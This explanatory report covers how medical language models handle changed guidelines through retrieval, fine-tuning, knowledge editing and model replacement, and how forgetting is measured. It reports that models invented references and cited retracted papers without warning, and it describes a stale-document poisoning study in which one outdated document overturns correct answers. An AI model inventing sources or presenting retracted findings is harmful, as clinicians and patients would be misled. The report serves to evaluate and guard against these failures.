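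Irrelevant passages explain part of this. The team picked 100 research questions for which every search method had found useful text. On these, keyword search raised Llama-3.1-70B's score from 41% to 66%. When the team mixed in 20 unrelated documents, the score fell to 26%, well below what the model scored with no documents. Qwen2.5-72B gained nothing from the relevant text.

Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, had 18 medical experts examine each step of a typical retrieval system. For each of 200 questions, the system searched a library of research papers, textbooks, Wikipedia and clinical guidelines and gave the model the 16 best matches. Only 21.8% of those passages contained information needed for an adequate answer, and for 31% of the questions none did. When asked whether poison ivy is contagious, the system retrieved passages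 about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama-3.1-8B used some of that material in its answer. With retrieval, the share of GPT-4o's answers without false statements fell from 68% to 62%.

The team then improved the search in two ways. The model first drafted an answer from memory, and the system searched with the draft instead of the question. A second model, trained on the experts' judgements, removed irrelevant passages. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on 2,374 exam-style questions compared with the same model without retrieval.

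| Model | Typical retrieval | Improved retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +2.1 | +6.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.7 | +2.6 |
| GPT-4o | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.6 | −1.0 |

The improved retrieval system beat the typical one for all nine models tested, but the two strongest still did best without retrieval. GPT-5.4 scored one point lower with the improved system than without retrieval, a difference that could be due to chance.

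Searching with a draft answer could also cause errors when advice has changed, though Kim and colleagues did not test this. In one of their cases about a child, the draft favoured the wrong infection, and the search then failed to find evidence for the right one. A draft that repeats the 2016 aspirin advice would probably steer the search towards the 2016 statement in the same way.

These results seem to conflict with the 15-point gain that Bergamaschi and colleagues measured when they supplied the updated text of changed recommendations. The questions probably account for most of the difference. Examination questions test established knowledge, which strong models already have, so extra passages can only distract them. But a model may have no other way to learn of a recommendation that changed last month. Kim and colleagues make a similar argument, and note that benchmarks like theirs rarely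 include recent guideline changes or a hospital's own protocols. Guan and colleagues did test changed guidelines and found little benefit on current advice, but their tools searched the research literature broadly. The studies also left out the commercial search tools for clinicians, which did better than general models in NOHARM.

A hospital can check whether retrieval helps its own system by testing it with and without retrieval on two separate sets of questions, one about advice that has changed and one about stable facts. If retrieval helps on the first set and hurts on the second, the library it searches probably contains too much general material.

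Citations need to be checked separately. In the experts' review, fewer than half of the retrieved passages that GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B cited were relevant to the question. GPT-4o called 400 mg the safest single dose of ibuprofen and cited a study that used that dose but did not examine its safety. Sources that the search had not returned made up 11% of GPT-4o's references and 35% of Llama's. The team looked up a sample of these and could not confirm the existence of 13% of GPT-4o's and 77% of Llama's. Software can block citations to documents outside the retrieved set, but only a reader can tell whether a cited passage supports the claim.

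### When the search returns old advice

Retrieval can also replace a correct answer with an outdated one. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 official reversals, 87 in medicine and the rest in law, software and platform rules. For each model, they kept the questions it answered correctly without documents, then asked them again with a single outdated document based on genuine earlier guidance.

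The document overturned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's when the models had no instruction to trust it. The figures rose to 66% and 75% when the researchers added an instruction that ended "if it conflicts with prior knowledge, follow the dated documentation". A hospital might well write an instruction like this to stop a model from relying on outdated memory, but it protects patients only as long as the document library is current.

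More accurate models were not safer when given outdated evidence. GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions correctly unaided, but one outdated document supplied with the question made it switch from a correct answer to a wrong one in 74 of 83 medical cases. When the document was current, four open models followed it in 97% to 100% of trials. Models can ignore a good passage and rely on what they learned in training, but in these experiments they did so much less often than they followed a bad one.

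A library that contains both versions is also unsafe, because a search may not distinguish between them. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes from "30 days" to "60 days". The two versions have nearly identical similarity scores for the same question. The two aspirin statements have the same problem, since both discuss whether people in their sixties should start the drug.

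Printing the date on each document does little to help models recognize outdated advice. Ahmed and colleagues took 50 reversals of medical advice with known changeover dates and showed models the same old document twice, once with a question dated before the change and once with a question dated after it. The models should have followed the document only for the earlier question, but the dates alone made little difference. When the researchers added a statement of when the old advice stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched correctly in all 50 cases. Llama-3.1-70B switched in 47 cases when the statement was a sentence and in all 50 when it was a small table. Smaller models improved much less. A label such as "replaced in April 2022, do not use for current advice" is therefore more useful than "published 2016".

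Developers can also change how documents are retrieved, before the model sees any text. Ahmed and colleagues gave the search one current and two outdated documents per question and changed the ranking to favour recent ones. This cut the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate. The benefit was small when dates were missing, and wrong dates could push an outdated document to the top. *VersionRAG* (2025) records how the versions of a document relate to each other. According to *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, VersionRAG answered 90% of questions about versioned documents correctly, against 58% for ordinary retrieval. Nobody has shown a similar gain on clinical guidelines. For a hospital with a few hundred guidelines, it is simpler to remove superseded versions from the live index so that the search cannot return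 them.

### Conflicting and retracted sources

Removing old guidelines from a library may not remove old advice, because its textbooks and research papers may repeat it. *Contradictions in Context* (Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues, 2025) tested how models answer when sources disagree. The team took standard questions from Australian patient leaflets on 1,476 medicines, such as whether a drug has side effects, and searched for research abstracts published between 1975 and 2025. Five models answered from three sets of abstracts: those that best matched the question, those that contradicted each other most, and those that contradicted each other least. The team scored the answers by how many words they shared with the leaflet.

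Javadi and colleagues report that the average score fell by 18.2% with the most contradictory abstracts, although their published scores for the five models show a drop of about 13%. Scores also fell by about 9% with the least contradictory abstracts, so much of the loss probably came from abstracts that matched the question less closely. Word overlap is also a crude measure, since a correct answer in different words scores badly. The study gives weak evidence that contradictions do harm. It gives no sign that medical training protects against them, because the medical model Med-LLaMA3 lost about as much as the general model GPT-OSS.

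Retracted papers are a more clear-cut problem, because the journal no longer stands behind the findings, but copies remain in databases and in training text. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models without internet access the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known retracted papers. In 82% to 88% of cases, the models replied that the paper had not been retracted. False alarms were rare, with at most 55 among 34,070 sound papers.

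Online tools do better, though not reliably. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) asked models "Which study concludes that...?" for each of 93 retracted stem-cell papers. ChatGPT-4o based 74 answers on a retracted paper and mentioned a retraction in about half of the 93. Grok 3 used retracted papers 69 times and gave a warning in 32 answers. DeepSeek used only one, but it invented references in 82 answers. Because the questions steered the models towards the retracted papers, finding them was not a mistake, but presenting their findings without a warning was dangerous.

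*Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Hammer, 2026) came closer to ordinary use by also asking for overviews of a topic. It tested nine free tools on 15 retracted papers, including a 2020 trial of hydroxychloroquine and azithromycin for COVID-19. In the overviews, Microsoft Copilot included the retracted paper without a warning for 2 of the 15, and SciSpace, a tool for researchers, did so for 8. Hammer also asked each tool to summarise the paper and to say whether and why it had been retracted. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering every question correctly for 8 papers, while the three research tools did so for none.

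Under the strict scoring, a reply that called a paper "controversial" without mentioning its retraction counted as wrong. The tools date from mid-2025, and 15 papers are too few to rank them firmly. Hammer suggests that the research tools did badly because several of them search databases that nobody regularly updates with retraction notices. If so, a hospital that buys a specialist tool still needs to check for retractions.

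### Applying the new text only in part

Even when the search finds the right passage and nothing contradicts it, the model may apply only some of the change. Zeng and colleagues built a test called ChronoEvo to measure how often this happens. They started from the guideline histories of Guan and colleagues and used GPT-5 to find pairs of documents in which the later one directly revised the earlier one. GPT-5 then extracted 1,849 changed recommendations and, in a separate pass, checked each against both texts. The 1,709 that passed come from 275 guideline lineages (successive versions of the same guideline).

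Zeng and colleagues sorted the changes into 12 kinds. Nearly a third (541) added a recommendation where there had been none. Others changed diagnosis (177), procedures (164), doses or schedules (152), the strength or certainty of the advice (149), a threshold (116) or monitoring (76). Some widened (104) or narrowed (65) the group of patients, and some removed (75) or replaced (73) advice. The last kind was for the 17 changes that fitted none of the others.

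The models were tested under three conditions. With full evidence, a model received the topic, the earlier recommendation and passages from the updated guideline, and had to write the updated recommendation. In the second condition it received the topic and the earlier recommendation, and in the third only the topic. GPT-5 judged whether the full-evidence answers reflected the direction of the change, were clinically consistent with the new advice, and carried over every clinically important part.

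| Model, with full evidence | Recognised the change | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 97.1% | 91.0% | 76.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.2% | 89.2% | 75.9% |
| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.0% | 83.0% | 63.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 91.3% | 82.4% | 62.3% |
| MedGemma-27B | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
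| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 89.8% | 78.0% | 58.2% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 91.9% | 80.7% | 57.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 92.5% | 86.0% | 55.1% |
| MedGemma-4B | 88.9% | 81.9% | 53.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |

Every model recognised far more changes than it fully incorporated. The gap was 20 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 for Qwen3-4B. Larger models did somewhat better, but Qwen3-32B, which has eight times as many weights as Qwen3-4B, scored less than five points higher on full incorporation. Medical training brought no visible advantage, since MedGemma-27B scored slightly below the smaller Qwen3-14B.

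An answer can be incomplete without being wrong. If a system tells a healthy 64-year-old not to start aspirin because of the risk of bleeding, the advice is safe to follow even if the system doesn't mention that the evidence on whether aspirin prevents bowel cancer is now inadequate. But the advice applies only to starting aspirin, and only to people without heart disease. If the system leaves out those limits and says that people over 60 should not take aspirin, a heart-attack survivor could stop taking it and come to harm.

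Two physicians reviewed 300 of Qwen3-4B's answers to see how often incomplete answers were also wrong. Of these, 144 did not fully incorporate the change, and 61 of those (42%) were clinically wrong. The other 83 left something out but were consistent with the new advice. Only one of the 62 wrong answers in the sample had fully incorporated the change, so checking for missing parts will also find nearly all the wrong answers. The sample overrepresented some difficult kinds of case, so the 42% may not hold for the whole set. The physicians accepted 52.0% of the answers as complete, while GPT-5 accepted 57.3%, which suggests that the percentages in the table are slightly too high.

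Qwen3-4B, the only model that Zeng and colleagues analysed in this detail, handled some kinds of change better than others. When new advice replaced old, it recognised the replacement in 94.5% of cases but fully incorporated it in 41.1%, the lowest rate for any kind of change. The rate of full incorporation was highest for removals, at 72.0%. The overall differences in this rate could be due to chance, and only the difference between replacements and removals held up in the paired comparisons.

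The evidence is firmer for answers that kept superseded advice. This happened in 10.7% of answers about a change in the strength or certainty of advice, 10.6% where the advice had been widened to more patients and 9.2% where it had been narrowed to fewer, but in only 3.0% of answers about additions. The 2022 aspirin statement changed both the strength of the advice and the ages it covers, so it combines two of the riskiest kinds of change. A hospital with little time for checking should begin with revisions like these.

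Zeng and colleagues also tried a stronger instruction, telling Qwen3-4B to put the updated evidence ahead of the earlier recommendation. The share of answers that kept outdated content fell from 5.9% to 4.3%, and the share that were clinically correct rose from 80.2% to 82.6%. Full incorporation rose only from 58.5% to 59.3%, which could be chance. The instruction seems to have helped the model drop old advice but not include all the conditions of the new advice. The system could instead display the current recommendation word for word beside its answer, so that the doctor sees any condition the answer leaves out.

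ChronoEvo is a limited guide to how a working system would perform. GPT-5 extracted the changes, verified them and graded the answers, and no clinician checked the full set of changes. A second grader, GPT-5.6 Sol, found nearly the same gap for Qwen3-4B, but it comes from the same company as GPT-5. The models received the right passages directly, so the test did not measure whether a search would have found them. The models also had to rewrite a recommendation, which is a different task from advising a particular patient.

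### What to check in the library

A hospital can prevent several of these failures by recording each document's publication date, the date it took effect and, once it is replaced, the date it stopped applying and a link to the new version. The experiments with changeover dates suggest putting the end date in the text the model receives, as well as in the database. The date on which the documents were copied also matters. The system in *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (2025) answers from guidelines by NICE, which issues guidance for the NHS in England. Its developers collected them on 16 July 2025, so anyone using that copy today would miss every change NICE has made since.

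Superseded guidelines should move from the live index to an archive that the system searches only for questions about an earlier date. For research papers, *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* recommends automatic checks against the retraction notices in Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, and PubMed, the US database of medical papers. It also notes that a tool for medical evidence can exclude retracted papers, while a general one may keep them with a clear label, because historians and researchers sometimes need them. After a retraction, someone should also check the library for reviews and textbook chapters that relied on the paper.

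Each record should include the country and issuing body so that the search can filter by them. The library in Kim and colleagues' study combined guidelines from British, Canadian, US and international bodies. A British hospital searching a library like this could get a correctly cited US threshold for starting a statin that is wrong for its patients.

Finally, a named person has to be responsible for the library, because software cannot detect every update. When Ahmed and colleagues tried to archive the official web pages behind their 87 medical reversals, 48 were unavailable or blocked automatic collection. A program that checks for new versions could miss changes to pages like these, so someone has to visit them or subscribe to the publisher's alerts.

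Kim and colleagues advise repeating the comparison of the system with and without retrieval whenever the model, the search method, the library or the intended use changes. When a single guideline is replaced, the owner can ask the system the questions whose answers should have changed and a few whose answers should not have. After the 2022 aspirin statement was added, for example, the owner would have asked about the 64-year-old, the 68-year-old woman who already takes aspirin, and a heart-attack survivor.

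## Training new medical knowledge into the model

Training new knowledge into the model changes the weights it uses for every answer, including answers that were already right, so a developer needs a good reason to do it. Replacing a guideline in a document library leaves the model unchanged.

Privacy and offline use are common reasons to run a model on a hospital's own computers. These reasons alone don't call for training, because document search can run on the same computers. Training becomes worthwhile when the small models that fit on local hardware aren't good enough. For example, a model trained mostly on English text may handle German clinical terms poorly, and a retrieved guideline won't fix that. Training can also give faster answers than retrieval, because each retrieved passage adds text the model has to process. Hospitals can also combine fine-tuning with retrieval, which worked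 better than either alone in the DriftMedQA experiments.

A developer can choose among three kinds of training, or move to a newer foundation model that someone else has trained.

| Method | What it changes | Main cost | Sign that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | Potentially all the weights, using a large body of medical text | Collecting and filtering the text, then tens to thousands of hours of chip time | Better factual answers, with changed advice scored separately |
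| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | All the weights or a small added set, using hundreds or thousands of examples | Writing the examples and having clinicians check them | Correct advice for patients who were not in the examples |
| Editing single facts | A few weights, or a small memory attached to the model | Little computing, but a lot of testing for each fact | Correct answers when the question is reworded, reversed or turned into a case |
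| Newer foundation model | Everything | Repeating every test and any earlier medical training | The new model meets the whole reliability requirement |

### Continued pretraining

Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, tracked what models gain as this training proceeds. They trained eight of Alibaba's Qwen models, with 0.5 billion to 8 billion weights, on 7.3 million German medical documents from the web, or about 9.5 billion tokens (words and word fragments). They then merged each trained model with its original, setting the weights partway between the two, to preserve the original's ability to follow instructions.

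The team saved each model at 18 points during training. They tested factual knowledge with German multiple-choice medical questions. To test written answers, they gave 216 medical prompts to each saved version and to the original model, then had GPT-5-mini pick the better reply to each prompt.

To compare how quickly judged answer quality and factual accuracy improved, the researchers fitted each score with a curve that rises steeply and then levels off. The share of the total gain reached after *x* billion tokens is 1 − e^(−*x*/τ), where a larger τ means slower improvement. This share reaches 90% when *x* = τ × ln 10, or about 2.3τ. Judged answer quality reached 90% of its total gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, and factual accuracy after 3.5 billion.

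The evidence for this difference is fairly weak. Only six models had usable curves on both measures, and answer quality levelled off first in five of them. If the two measures really improved at the same speed, a result at least this lopsided would occur about 6% of the time (p = 0.06). The test had little power with so few models, since even six out of six would have given a p-value of about 0.03.

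Two other measurements support the same conclusion. When GPT-5-mini scored the answers, helpfulness, clarity and engagement levelled off early, while factuality kept improving until the end of training. The mix of words in the answers, measured without an AI judge, completed 90% of its shift after a median of 1.9 billion tokens. The models apparently learned to sound medical before they had learned most of the facts. A developer who stops training once reviewers prefer the new answers could therefore release a model that sounds more expert than it is.

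Doll and colleagues tested the merged models in German on mathematics, science, common sense and general knowledge, and all eight matched or beat their originals on average. Merging mattered most for mathematics. The Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights scored 71.2% on school maths problems before training, 57.9% after training and 72.2% after merging. The largest Qwen3 model still scored 2.6 points lower on maths after merging than it had originally, a difference that could be due to chance.

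The medical results were less reassuring, with only two of the eight models scoring higher than their original versions on 180 German conversations from HealthBench. The scores are noisy with so few conversations, but they give no sign that the training reliably improved medical answers.

The study also does not show whether continued pretraining replaces outdated advice, because the team did not score changed recommendations separately. Medical text often repeats outdated advice, so a developer updating a model this way has to filter the text by date as well as subject.

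Computing need not be the largest expense. The Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights took 31 hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips, or about 250 chip-hours, which would cost roughly $750 at an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour. One of the Qwen3 models needed nearly 2,000 hours on a different type of chip.

### Fine-tuning on questions and answers

A hospital can fine-tune a commercial model without holding its weights. It uploads example questions and answers, and the supplier gives it access to a customised version. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *FineTuneBench*, tested such services from OpenAI and Google on 125 real changes in medical guidance. For each model, they picked 50 changes it did not already follow and trained it on a direct question about each. For each change, they then asked the model the same question and gave it a short patient case that depended on the change.

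| Model | Correct on the trained question | Correct on the patient case |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 96% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 30% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 60% | 36% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 26% | 22% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 16% | 16% |

One change raised the age for routine vaccination against RSV, a respiratory virus, from 60 to 75 for adults without other illnesses. After training, GPT-4o gave the new age when asked for it. But when a healthy 72-year-old woman asked about the vaccine, the model recommended it because she was over 60.

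The paper's main figure for updated knowledge, 19%, averages the medical cases with changes to programming code, which the models handled much worse. The average for the medical cases alone was about 32%. Even that is generous, because it uses each model's best score from any length of training. All five models are now old, so the percentages can't be used to judge today's services, but a hospital can easily repeat the test on a current service.

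The form of the training examples also matters. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (Huang, Quan and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Chinese company Xunfei Healthcare, started from the guidelines of the NCCN, an alliance of US cancer centres. The team asked Qwen3-4B whether each current recommendation was correct and kept the ones it rejected. They turned these into training questions in four formats, using the same 2,530 patient cases and a similar amount of text for each format.

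The four formats are short answer, fill-in-the-blank, choosing all the correct options for one patient, and extended matching, in which several patients share one list of possible answers. A question about aspirin in this last format might describe a healthy 64-year-old, a healthy 55-year-old and a heart-attack survivor, and offer "do not start", "decide individually" and "continue" as answers. The model has to learn how the three patients differ as well as the new rule.

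The team tested the results on SEER-Bench, a set of 1,992 cases based on US cancer registry records. The model must work out the stage of each cancer, which describes how far the cancer has spread and helps determine treatment. A stricter score requires both the stage and the reasoning to be right. The team used HealthBench Professional to check whether the model still answers clinicians' other questions well.

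| System | Stage correct | Stage and reasoning correct | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 57.6% | 50.7% | 0.247 |
| Trained with extended matching | 64.8% | 59.6% | 0.263 |
| Trained with short answers | 62.7% | 52.1% | 0.253 |
| Trained with multiple correct options | 61.7% | 55.1% | 0.243 |
| Trained with fill-in-the-blank | 61.5% | 50.9% | 0.237 |
| Basic retrieval, no training | 59.6% | 47.2% | 0.177 |
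| Edited with the RECIPE method | 63.8% | 49.2% | 0.099 |
| GPT-5.4, no update | 65.1% | 63.4% | 0.538 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no update | 67.3% | 64.2% | 0.503 |

Each percentage has a margin of error of about two points, so extended matching's lead over short answers in naming the stage is small. Its lead in reasoning is much larger. Training with blanks raised the share of correct stages by almost four points but barely improved the reasoning, so that model often gave the right stage but could not justify it.

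Some of the gain probably came from practice with cancer cases in general. Extended matching added 7.9 points on cases where the staging rules had changed in at least three successive revisions, and 6.3 points on cases where the rules had changed less often. If the training had worked only by replacing old rules, the second gain should have been much smaller.

Huang and colleagues also give a real example of an outdated answer key lowering scores after a successful update. In MedGUIDE, an existing test, only 43.8% of the key's answers to questions about the most common type of lung cancer still agreed with the current guideline. Every updated model scored below the original on these questions, and the one trained with extended matching fell from 32.7% to 23.2%. On the liver cancer questions, where 92.2% of the key's answers were still correct, the same model rose from 63.1% to 82.1%.

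### Editing single facts

Knowledge editing is meant to change one fact in a model without affecting anything else. One method, MEMIT, calculates a small change to the weights in a few layers so that the model gives the new answer to a given question. Another, GRACE, keeps the original weights and stores corrections in an attached memory, which is used when a question closely resembles a stored one. *Editing Factual Knowledge and Explanatory Ability of Medical Large Language Models* (2024) adapted knowledge editing to medicine by first tracing which layers are most involved in a piece of medical knowledge.

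Researchers had reported success rates above 90% for knowledge editing on general-knowledge tests. In *Beyond Memorization*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025) tried six editing methods, including a light form of fine-tuning, on medical exam questions that three small models had answered wrongly. In most cases, the models then answered fewer than half of the edited questions correctly. Some of those correct answers may have been luck. On four-option questions from Indian entrance exams, the smallest model scored 14% to 33% after editing, while guessing would have scored 25%.

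Results on new clinical scenarios that needed the same fact were also poor. AlphaEdit, generally the best method, answered 28% to 57% of them correctly. Chen and colleagues improved all the methods they retested by editing in an explanation of the answer instead of the answer alone. The model itself wrote the explanation from a reference text. Average scores rose by 6% to 11%. Like the extended matching result, this suggests that a model can apply a fact more widely when the training material includes the reasons for it.

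Thede, Atri and colleagues (2026), in *MedKIT*, measured how far the effects of an update extend. They used 12 methods to update five small models, in weekly batches, with 283 comparisons of cancer treatments published since the start of 2025. Each update was a question about whether one treatment was better than, worse than or no different from another. Before any update, the models answered about 35% of the questions correctly, close to the 33% expected from guessing.

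The three fine-tuning methods raised that score by an average of 49 percentage points. The gain shrank to 36 points when the researchers reworded the question and to 19 when they swapped the two treatments, which changed the right answer from "better" to "worse". The strongest editing method, MEMOIR, gained 60, 51 and 14 points on these three tests. GRACE gained 46 points on the original question and almost nothing on the reworded one, probably because the new wording no longer matched what was stored in its memory.

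No method brought a meaningful gain when the models had to compare the two treatments in their own words or recommend a treatment. The recommendation test is not very sensitive, since an answer that mentions neither treatment gets a neutral score. About 43% of the comparisons in the full collection also found no difference between treatments, so learning them should not change a model's recommendation. The written comparison names both treatments, so the lack of gain on that task is stronger evidence that the updates did not carry over.

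Retrieval, the alternative to training, was also difficult in this study. Keyword search found the right paper among its top three results only about 40% of the time and raised scores on the original question by 11 points. When Thede and colleagues gave the models the right evidence directly, scores rose by 20 to 50 points, although they describe the gains on open-ended questions as weak in the paper's appendix.

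A hospital can use this approach for each recommendation it trains into a model. For the 2022 aspirin statement, the tester would ask the trained question, a reworded version, and a reversed one (such as which age groups should not start aspirin), then run the same patient cases used to check a change to the document library.

Repeated editing can damage a model far more than a single edit. In Chen and colleagues' tests, two Llama models answered no trivia or arithmetic questions correctly after 50 successive edits with MEMIT.

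### Why old text survives training

Fine-tuning makes the new examples more probable but does not specifically remove an outdated guideline the model has already learned. An example that contradicts the old advice mainly changes the model's responses to similar questions. This may be why GPT-4o could give the new recommended age for RSV vaccination and still advise the 72-year-old based on the old one.

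Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine Prevalence Characteristics and Implications*, measured how much training text a model can still reproduce word for word after fine-tuning. They tested Meditron-7B, a version of Llama 2 further pretrained on medical papers and clinical guidelines. They prompted it with the first 50 tokens of guideline documents from its training data and recorded every case where its output reproduced 50 consecutive tokens of the training text. Then they fine-tuned it on medical questions and repeated the test.

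Both versions reproduced about 72% of the guideline passages that at least one of them reproduced. Of the passages that the original version had memorised, about 79% survived (71.79 ÷ (71.79 + 18.97)). This share is higher because it excludes passages that only the fine-tuned version reproduced. With prompts of 500 tokens, the overlap between the two versions rose to 87%. For summaries of research papers, the overlap ranged from 50% to 76%, depending on the length of the prompt.

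Much of the surviving text may have had no medical use. Of the 400 memorised passages the researchers read from the guideline collection, 192 were the same website disclaimer. The study shows that unrelated training leaves old text in place. It didn't test whether old advice would survive a deliberate attempt to replace it, because the fine-tuning questions weren't written to contradict the guidelines. Even so, developers can't assume that new examples have displaced the old advice, so they have to check whether the updated model still accepts it.

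A hospital that trains its own model to keep patient data private could still leak that data, because the model can retain identifying details and reproduce them. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 3 model on 10,000 inpatient records from Yale New Haven Health without removing identifying details. The accuracy of its first-choice diagnosis rose from 48.6% to 54.8%, but its outputs also reproduced 3,192 pieces of protected patient information, including 901 names. Removing identifying details before training would reduce the risk but not eliminate it, since reviewers of 200 sampled outputs found 30 identifying details that the detection software had missed.

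### Moving to a newer foundation model

The fourth option is to leave the training to the foundation model's supplier. Without special training, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 named the cancer stage on SEER-Bench about as accurately as the updated Qwen3-4B or slightly better, and they did far better on HealthBench Professional. Size alone did not explain their accuracy on cancer stages, because Qwen3-235B, with almost 60 times as many weights as Qwen3-4B, reached only 59.3%. Two older medical models with 70 billion weights scored 58.1% and 60.2%.

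A hospital that must run its model locally could install a larger model instead of training a smaller one, if its computers can run it. Doll and colleagues compared their adapted Qwen2.5 model, which has 7 billion weights, with the unadapted 14-billion-weight version. Training raised the smaller model's judged score against the larger from 0.26 to 0.46, where 0.5 would mean the two were equal, so the larger model's answers were still judged slightly better.

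Replacing the foundation model means repeating any medical training done on the old one. A later knowledge cutoff doesn't guarantee that the new model has learned a particular revision, as the gradual decline in TempoMed-Bench showed. Because any answer may change, the hospital also has to repeat its full set of tests, including those on stable facts.

For a single urgent change such as the 2022 aspirin statement, giving the model the new text in its prompt is more dependable than any of these methods. Doll and colleagues likewise recommend retrieval from curated sources where factual precision matters most. Training is better suited to scheduled releases that improve a small model's language and clinical reasoning, using examples built from patient cases and explanations. Between releases, developers can add the latest recommendations to the document library.

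## Measuring and limiting what an update makes the model forget

A developer who trains a model on the 2022 aspirin statement needs to know what the model forgot as a result, and whether a different method would have preserved it.

### How new training overwrites old answers

The weights that produce a model's advice on aspirin also help it do arithmetic, read drug labels and write grammatical sentences. Each training step adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the new examples alone, so it can make an old answer less probable without detecting or correcting the change.

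Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Forgetting in Language Models* with a tiny model of two million weights. They trained it on four tasks in turn: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits and a variant of addition. Training on each new task wiped out its accuracy on the earlier ones. When they mixed in examples of the earlier tasks, the model could still do all four.

Forgetting also depends on how much capacity the model has left for new knowledge. Marek and colleagues trained two small models on Spanish while penalising drift in their earlier abilities. The model that had seen about 20 words or word fragments per weight in pretraining learned Spanish without getting worse at English, but the one that had seen about 17,000 per weight could improve its Spanish only by losing English. Because small models are cheap to run, companies often train them on a great deal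 of text, so the models that fit on a hospital's own computers may have the least spare capacity. Nearly all the models in these experiments had 46 million weights or fewer, and the effect could be weaker in a medical model with billions.

### Average performance and backward transfer

To measure forgetting, a tester scores every task again after each stage of training. If R(*t*, *i*) is the accuracy on task *i* after training on task *t*, and there are *T* tasks, the two usual measures are:

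Average performance = [R(*T*, 1) + R(*T*, 2) + … + R(*T*, *T*)] ÷ *T*

Backward transfer = the average of R(*T*, *i*) − R(*i*, *i*) over the first *T* − 1 tasks

Average performance describes the final model. Backward transfer compares each task's final score with its score just after the model learned it, so negative values mean forgetting. The last task doesn't count towards backward transfer because no training came after it. Suppose a developer trains a model on three tasks:

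| Task | Accuracy just after learning it | Accuracy at the end | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 62% | −18 |
| B | 75% | 70% | −5 |
| C | 82% | 82% | |

Backward transfer is (−18 − 5) ÷ 2 = −11.5 points, and average performance is (62 + 70 + 82) ÷ 3 = 71.3%. A low average alone doesn't show whether the model forgot its tasks or never learned them. Here the model averaged 79% on the three tasks just after training on each, so it learned them well and then lost nearly eight points.

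A model's average accuracy on a task can stay the same even when it starts getting some questions wrong that it used to get right. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) therefore count the questions that change from right to wrong separately from those that change from wrong to right. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly both before and after an update, but gets ten newly wrong and ten others newly right, backward transfer, measured as the change in accuracy, is zero, while forgetting by their count is 10%.

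Some of those changes could be due to luck, because a model that guessed right before the update may guess wrong after it. With four options and 80% accuracy, 20% ÷ 3, or 6.7%, of all answers are expected to be lucky guesses. A fifth of those would be wrong after the update, so luck explains about 1.3 of the 10 points.

### Ten medical tasks in a row

The most direct medical evidence comes from *MedCL-Bench* (2026). Zeng, Zhou and colleagues collected ten public biomedical datasets covering five tasks: answering research questions, checking scientific claims, finding relations between drugs, genes and diseases, classifying documents, and assigning topics to papers. They trained a model on one dataset after another, with up to 1,000 examples from each, and repeated this in eight orders. The main model was T5-base, an older general model with 222 million weights.

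The team compared eleven strategies, eight of which appear below. Joint training, which uses all ten datasets at once, shows what the model could achieve without forgetting. The last column gives the mean of the published values for the eight orders.

| Strategy | Average performance, lowest to highest order | Mean backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 75–77% | Not applicable |
| Separate adapters | 72–73% | Not reported |
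| Gradient constraints (GEM) | 67–74% | −4.3 |
| Replay of stored examples | 58–64% | −10.7 |
| Equal penalty on changing any weight (L2) | 52–70% | −16.6 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 41–56% | −26.3 |
| Small added weights (O-LoRA) | 35–48% | −34.4 |
| Plain sequential training | 19–36% | −46.1 |

Plain training failed because the model forgot the tasks, not because they were too hard. In the first task order, it ended at 23.4% accuracy with a backward transfer of −52.1, so the model had averaged about 70% on the tasks just after learning them (23.4 + 0.9 × 52.1) and then lost two-thirds of that accuracy.

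The worst result, 19%, probably means the model did no better than guessing on the older tasks. If it scored about 70% on its latest task, it averaged only about 14% on the other nine, even though two of the ten tasks have only two possible answers. The model may have been answering old tasks with labels from newer ones.

Question answering and relation finding usually lost the least performance, and assigning several topics to a paper lost the most. Part of this difference comes from the scoring, which counts a topic answer as correct only if every label matches. The questions had yes, no or maybe answers and came with a passage to read, so their relatively stable scores are weak evidence of how well a model retains the advice it writes from memory.

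Task order greatly affected some strategies. The equal penalty scored 52% in one order and 70% in another, so a developer who tests only one order could badly misjudge it. Hospitals also can't choose the order in which medical societies revise their guidelines.

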